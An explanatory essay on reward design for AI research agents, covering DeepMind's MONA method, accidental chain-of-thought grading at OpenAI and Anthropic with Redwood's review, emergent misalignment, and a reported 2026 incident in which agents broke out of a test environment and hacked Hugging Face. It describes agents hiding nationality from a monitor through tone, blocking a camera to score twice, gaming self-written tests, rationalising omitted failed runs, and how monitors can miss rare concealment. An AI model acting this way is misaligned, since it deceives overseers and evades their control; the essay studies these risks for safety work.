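Researchers first compared the two kinds of feedback on mathematics problems. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* did so in 2022, and Lightman and colleagues, including Leike and Sutskever, studied step-level feedback further in 2023. Leike later said that scoring the steps had worked better than rewarding correct final answers. But unlike a step in a mathematics solution, an agent's step can change how the grader judges the next one, for example when the agent writes its own tests or edits its own data.

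In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for a training method that would remove the incentive to do this. They distinguish single-step reward hacking, in which one undesired action earns a high reward, from multi-step reward hacking, in which the agent needs at least two steps that work only in combination. For example, an agent might design an easy test and then build a method that passes it.

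Scoring each step does not prevent the multi-step kind, because ordinary reinforcement learning also credits a step with the rewards that come after it. At step $i$, it favours the action that maximizes

$$r_i + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r_j\right]$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for the current step, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, removes the sum and puts an overseer's judgment in its place:

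$$r_i^{I} + r_i^{A}$$

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the task's chances of success, made without seeing what happens next. The algorithm is myopic because it accounts only for the current step. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only those whose steps look worthwhile to the overseer.

In the table's invented example, an agent designs a test at its first step and a method at its second. Designing the test earns no immediate reward, and $\gamma$ is 1.

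| First step | Approval | Expected later reward | Credit in ordinary training | Credit in MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design a demanding test | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Design an easy test | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.6 |

Ordinary training reinforces the easy test even though the overseer prefers the demanding one. MONA reinforces the demanding test as long as the overseer sees no special merit in the easy one, even if the overseer doesn't realize that an easy test would help the agent cheat later. If the overseer mistakenly gave the easy test a score of 0.9, MONA would reinforce it, as ordinary training does.

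Approval can come from human ratings, a reward model or an AI system that applies written rules. It can also come from much slower sources, such as a prediction market or a whole research project, because training does not have to happen in real time. But it must not be based on the actual result of the agent's action. Farquhar and colleagues tested breaking this rule by letting a frozen model finish the task and using its result as the approval. Reward hacking returned because the agent learned to influence the frozen model. By the same reasoning, a critic that learns from final rewards would probably not be a safe source of approval.

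Farquhar and colleagues also prove that under MONA an agent has no incentive to influence future states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval it is about to receive, for example by making a useless experiment sound promising.

### Loan decisions and a hidden nationality

One experiment used simulated loan applications. The agent, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model, first rewrote an application to leave out the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalized any mention of it. The agent then read only the rewritten version and accepted or rejected the applicant.

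Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that agents could get more reward by cheating. The applicant's cash flow, positive or negative, matched the correct decision 70% of the time, and nationality matched it 100%. They trained one set of agents with ordinary reinforcement learning and another with MONA, and gave both the same scores for each step.

The ordinary agents scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the applicant's nationality. They almost never triggered the monitor, and their average penalty stayed below 0.002 on a scale that runs to 1. They had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. One applicant was a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application described her as Welsh, which in this data meant she should get the loan, the agents noted her "very low debt-to-income ratio" in the summary. When it described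 her as English, which meant she should be rejected, they warned that she had very little disposable income.

The researchers changed only the nationality in each application to confirm that it caused the decisions. The ordinary agents' performance fell sharply, but the MONA agents' performance did not change. The MONA agents had scored about as well as an agent can without using nationality.

A mistake in one run of the experiment bears on OpenAI's position. The researchers reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the agent would have earned more by mentioning nationality openly. The agent still concealed nationality, conveying it through tone. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training began. The penalty therefore did not cause the concealment, and removing it would probably not have ended it. This result may not carry over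 to a private chain of thought, because the text was a summary.

Each loan episode had only two steps, far fewer than a research project would have. Farquhar and colleagues studied longer episodes in a toy grid world, where an agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole under a camera. The episode is meant to end there, but an agent that first blocks the camera can push in a second box and score again. The agent behaved as intended when training optimized only a few steps ahead, but learned to block the camera when training optimized further ahead. With a less reliable overseer, training had to optimize further ahead before the agent could do the task well.

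### What approval would cost a research agent

An agent trained with MONA will almost by definition earn less measured reward than one trained in the ordinary way. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought the move was a blunder and understood only after the game that it was brilliant. An overseer would have disapproved of it, so a program trained on an overseer's approval would probably never have learned to play it.

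Alignment research has similar cases. Wen and colleagues report that the Claude agents in Anthropic's April trial succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. If those researchers had been scoring each step of a MONA agent, they would presumably have given these directions low scores, and training would have steered the agent away from them.

An agent can earn less measured reward and still do better work. In another of the DeepMind experiments, an agent wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Agents trained in the ordinary way scored well by writing tests that were correct but trivial. MONA agents scored lower on their own tests but higher on high-quality held-out tests. A developer who uses MONA gives up good unexpected results as well as bad ones, so its value depends on how far the developer trusts the final score.

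Alignment research often has no trustworthy final score, which favours approval. But approval depends on people who can tell early whether a direction is promising, and the field has few of them. The overseer can delegate the judgment to a better predictor, but this creates a new risk. In the loan task, traders in a prediction market might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict that the agent will score well, which would lead the overseer to approve the trick.

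The developer also has to choose the size of a step. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest unit that an overseer can judge accurately. Each step must also be too small for the agent to do serious harm in it, because MONA doesn't prevent single-step reward hacking. In the programming task, for example, an agent could still write a program that just printed the answers its tests expected. Developers can compromise by optimizing over a fixed number of future steps and using approval for everything beyond them. This generally makes the agent more capable but also gives it more room for multi-step reward hacking.

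The training that Leike described in 2023 closely resembles MONA, and he was willing to accept a possible loss of capability. Farquhar and colleagues were more reluctant to accept that loss, and in January 2025 they advised developers not to use MONA on current systems yet and to improve monitoring first. They made an exception for developers who could not tolerate even rare disguised failures and did not trust their monitors to catch them.

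They agree with OpenAI that training a model to satisfy a monitor can teach it to evade the monitor, much as a weak antibiotic selects for resistant bacteria. A developer that uses ordinary reinforcement learning should therefore be wary of making the monitor's output part of the reward.

### When graders saw the reasoning

OpenAI has had trouble keeping its rule. In 2026 it disclosed that graders had been able to read the chains of thought of several recent models during reinforcement learning. It found the mistake after building a system to detect such exposure and running it on past training. OpenAI claimed that the models' reasoning was still a reliable guide to their behaviour. It showed a draft to Redwood Research, an AI safety research organization, which assesses the claim in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

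OpenAI's main evidence was that access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and that the models' monitorability score, which measures how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour, stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found the monitorability score unaffected, but did not repeat it for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

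Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI and said the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the discovery would otherwise have caused. It estimated a chance of perhaps 3% that training had taught the models not to mention worrying aims.

To show how both tests could miss such an effect, Redwood imagined a model that mentions a power-seeking aim in 0.1% of the affected attempts and loses reward only in those. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts, so the penalty would apply to about 15 attempts in a million. (Redwood gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) Such a rare penalty would hardly change the graders' average scores, and the model could stop mentioning its aim without becoming harder to monitor in the situations the monitorability score covers.

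Even such a small share could matter in a very large training run. If the run contained ten trillion tokens, which Redwood considers possible, 15 in a million would be 150 million tokens. OpenAI ran experiments on how much grading it takes to change a model's reasoning, and all but one involved more affected samples than any of the released models. Redwood found these experiments convincing for the properties OpenAI had measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but a rare admission of a bad aim might disappear with less grading.

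A model that had learned this silence might still reveal a harmful plan when it tried to carry one out. Redwood therefore thinks the mistake weakened developers' evidence about models' goals more than it weakened their ability to catch harmful actions as they happen. Both matter for an automated alignment researcher. A developer that hands over research needs to know whether the system is trying to do it well, and may not be able to tell from the results.

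Anthropic has made the same mistake on a larger scale. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function in the training of Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had affected a much smaller number of training episodes for Opus 4.6, the model that did the research in Anthropic's April trial.

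Developers could prevent such accidents with better checks, but Redwood also describes how reasoning can become less revealing even when no grader reads it. OpenAI sometimes trains new models on the outputs of older ones, so a new model could inherit an older one's habits of concealment. Training on a model's answers can also spill over into its chain of thought. If graders reward polite and harmless answers, for instance, the model may begin to reason the same way. Redwood thinks it very plausible that both effects matter more than the small amount of accidental grading. The spillover weakens OpenAI's argument because leaving the reasoning unscored removes only the direct incentive to hide.

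### Less to read, and less reason to trust it

Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing". Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise many of these interactions. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. As pretraining improves, they can do more without writing out their reasoning.

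All of this applies to research agents. Anthropic's agents shared a forum, and their posts were both messages and part of the group's reasoning. A developer may want to score the posts for honesty to train agents to report their results accurately, but doing so also puts pressure on some of the reasoning it wants to observe.

Pachocki still considers monitoring critical and hopes to make models' reasoning easier to monitor. He also wants to train monitors that have direct access to a network's internal computations, which do not depend on what the model writes. He expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit how fast AI can progress.

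Besides rewarding good conduct, developers can build on what a model learned in pretraining, for instance by adding data that encourages it to think in an aligned way. Pachocki warns that after enough training on very hard objectives, such a model can learn motivated reasoning, in which it twists its aligned-seeming thoughts to justify whatever achieves the goal. He thinks this probably happened in recent cybersecurity incidents involving another developer's model.

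A research agent whose reward rises when its method beats earlier ones might write, after three failed runs and one success, "The failed runs used a poor random seed, and including them would mislead the reader." The agent is open about both its decision and its reason, and a monitor that looks for stated intentions to deceive would find none. To catch the problem, the monitor would have to judge whether the reason was good, which takes some understanding of the research.

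OpenAI's argument covers a model that hides its reasons, but not one that has learned to give itself bad reasons. Pachocki thinks strong pressure for outcomes can produce the second kind of model. Approving individual steps would reduce the pressure from a distant goal, but an overseer could find the same bad reasons persuasive.

### Reward hacking that spreads, and the attack on Hugging Face

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that learning to cheat on a task can substantially affect the rest of a model's behaviour. Their model learned to exploit its reward in the kind of training Anthropic uses for its products, and became misaligned as a side effect. Such misalignment is called "emergent" because the training did not aim at it. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) followed this up at the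 UK's AI Security Institute, outside a company's production training, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, and released their code, data and models.

Anthropic's result weakens Shah's argument that week-long training episodes would keep a model's cheating within the week. Shah had not ruled out wider effects, and the result is evidence that they can occur.

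Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which drew on the agents' chains of thought, concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

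One would expect agents that had learned to pursue scores to be interested in the scorer, so METR's finding about motive is consistent with the view that outcome reward caused the behaviour. But the attack took place during an evaluation, and the finding doesn't show which part of the agents' training was responsible.

The incident also somewhat supports OpenAI's position, because investigators could learn about the agents' motives by reading their reasoning. But readable reasoning can help prevent an attack only if a person or a monitoring system reads it in time, and it did not prevent this one. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that the company had not been monitoring all training and other model use that involved tools.

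OpenAI has since required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools when the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough AI investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

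OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August its largest planned run was still on hold. The company attributed the slowdown to the attack and to early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities.

OpenAI also changed what it rewards. It said it was applying its main alignment techniques at more stages of training, using reward models that better detect and discourage unsafe behaviour, and training more for honesty. Graders that cover more of the model's behaviour leave it fewer gaps to exploit. But if training on visible behaviour also affects the model's reasoning, as Redwood fears, these graders may make the chain of thought look better than the model is.

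On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, as used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

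According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI proposes that several senior managers review each safety case and that any of them can veto the training run. A run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. Developers should also be able to trace every later use of a model that turns out to be misaligned, including as a grader or a source of training data. Tracing matters for automated research because a misaligned grader could pass its preferences to every agent it scores.

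OpenAI had introduced safety cases by November, and it says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it evaluates monitorability during training as well as before deployment. It relies more on monitoring and isolation during training because it is less certain at that stage that a model is aligned. Regular measurements should reveal a large loss of monitorability early, but they might miss the rare silence that Redwood described, because it could leave the score unchanged.

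### Research that people can follow

Even an agent with no bad intentions could produce research that people cannot check. Wen and colleagues expect hard-to-verify ideas to emerge eventually "if we only optimize for outcome rewards". Researchers would then know that a method raises a score, but not why. They would have little reason to trust it on a more powerful model, where nobody may be able to measure the score.

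As a remedy, they suggest legibility training, or training agents to do work that people can follow. They do not describe a procedure, but one possibility would be to show reviewers an agent's explanation of its method and have them predict how the method will perform in new settings. The agent would receive a higher reward when the reviewers predict correctly.

Suppose the reward is the fraction of the performance gap a method recovers plus 0.2 times the share of its results that reviewers predict correctly. A method that recovers 0.80 of the gap, with 40% of its results predicted correctly, would earn 0.88. A method that recovers 0.75, with 90% predicted correctly, would earn 0.93. Training would favour the second method, which people understand better, even though it recovers 0.05 less of the gap.

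Legibility training could reward some discoveries that MONA would discourage. Experts did not see the point of AlphaGo's move 37 in advance but understood it afterwards, and legibility training can still reward an explanation that comes after the result. However, it again gives the agent a reason to plan over the whole project, and also a reason to make its work look clear.

A developer that followed OpenAI's rule would have to score only the finished explanation, not the chain of thought. The explanation might then differ from the agent's real reasons. Comparing the explanation with the chain of thought could reveal this, provided the reward did not depend on the comparison.

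### How far outcome reward is part of the plans

OpenAI has said that it scales up training on the outcomes of a model's reasoning and tries not to supervise the reasoning itself. Its automated researcher will presumably build on models trained this way, but OpenAI has not said how it will train that system.

OpenAI's account of its training does not neatly fit the narrower idea of scoring only the final result of an episode, because the company also rewards honesty and penalizes unsafe behaviour. It has not said whether such a penalty applies to the action that caused it or to the whole attempt. If a run of 200 actions earns 0.7 for its result and loses 0.2 for one forbidden action, the algorithm could apply the 0.2 penalty to that action alone, or assign the combined score of 0.5 to all 200 actions. Outsiders would describe both methods as a mixture of rewards for results and conduct, but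 only the first gives the model information about which action was wrong.

One can also reasonably infer that OpenAI will reward its automated researcher for the final results of long projects, since the company wants a system that completes such projects and its reasoning models made their early progress on problems with definite answers. But Pachocki has said that models need to learn to evaluate partial progress, and a developer could use such evaluations as rewards along the way.

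There is less evidence about the other two developers. Anthropic described exposing chains of thought as an error, which suggests that it, too, tries to keep them out of the reward. Wen and colleagues discuss rewarding only outcomes as a possibility with a known danger, and they expect research agents used in production to have less precise goals as well, such as whether a method runs efficiently on the available hardware. MONA shows that some DeepMind researchers take rewarding the steps seriously, but they advise against using the method on current systems, so the paper is poor evidence of how the company trains its agents.

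A developer could rely on both safety arguments by having an overseer approve each of an agent's actions in advance, as in MONA, and leaving the chain of thought unscored for a monitor to read. No developer appears to have announced plans to train a research agent this way.
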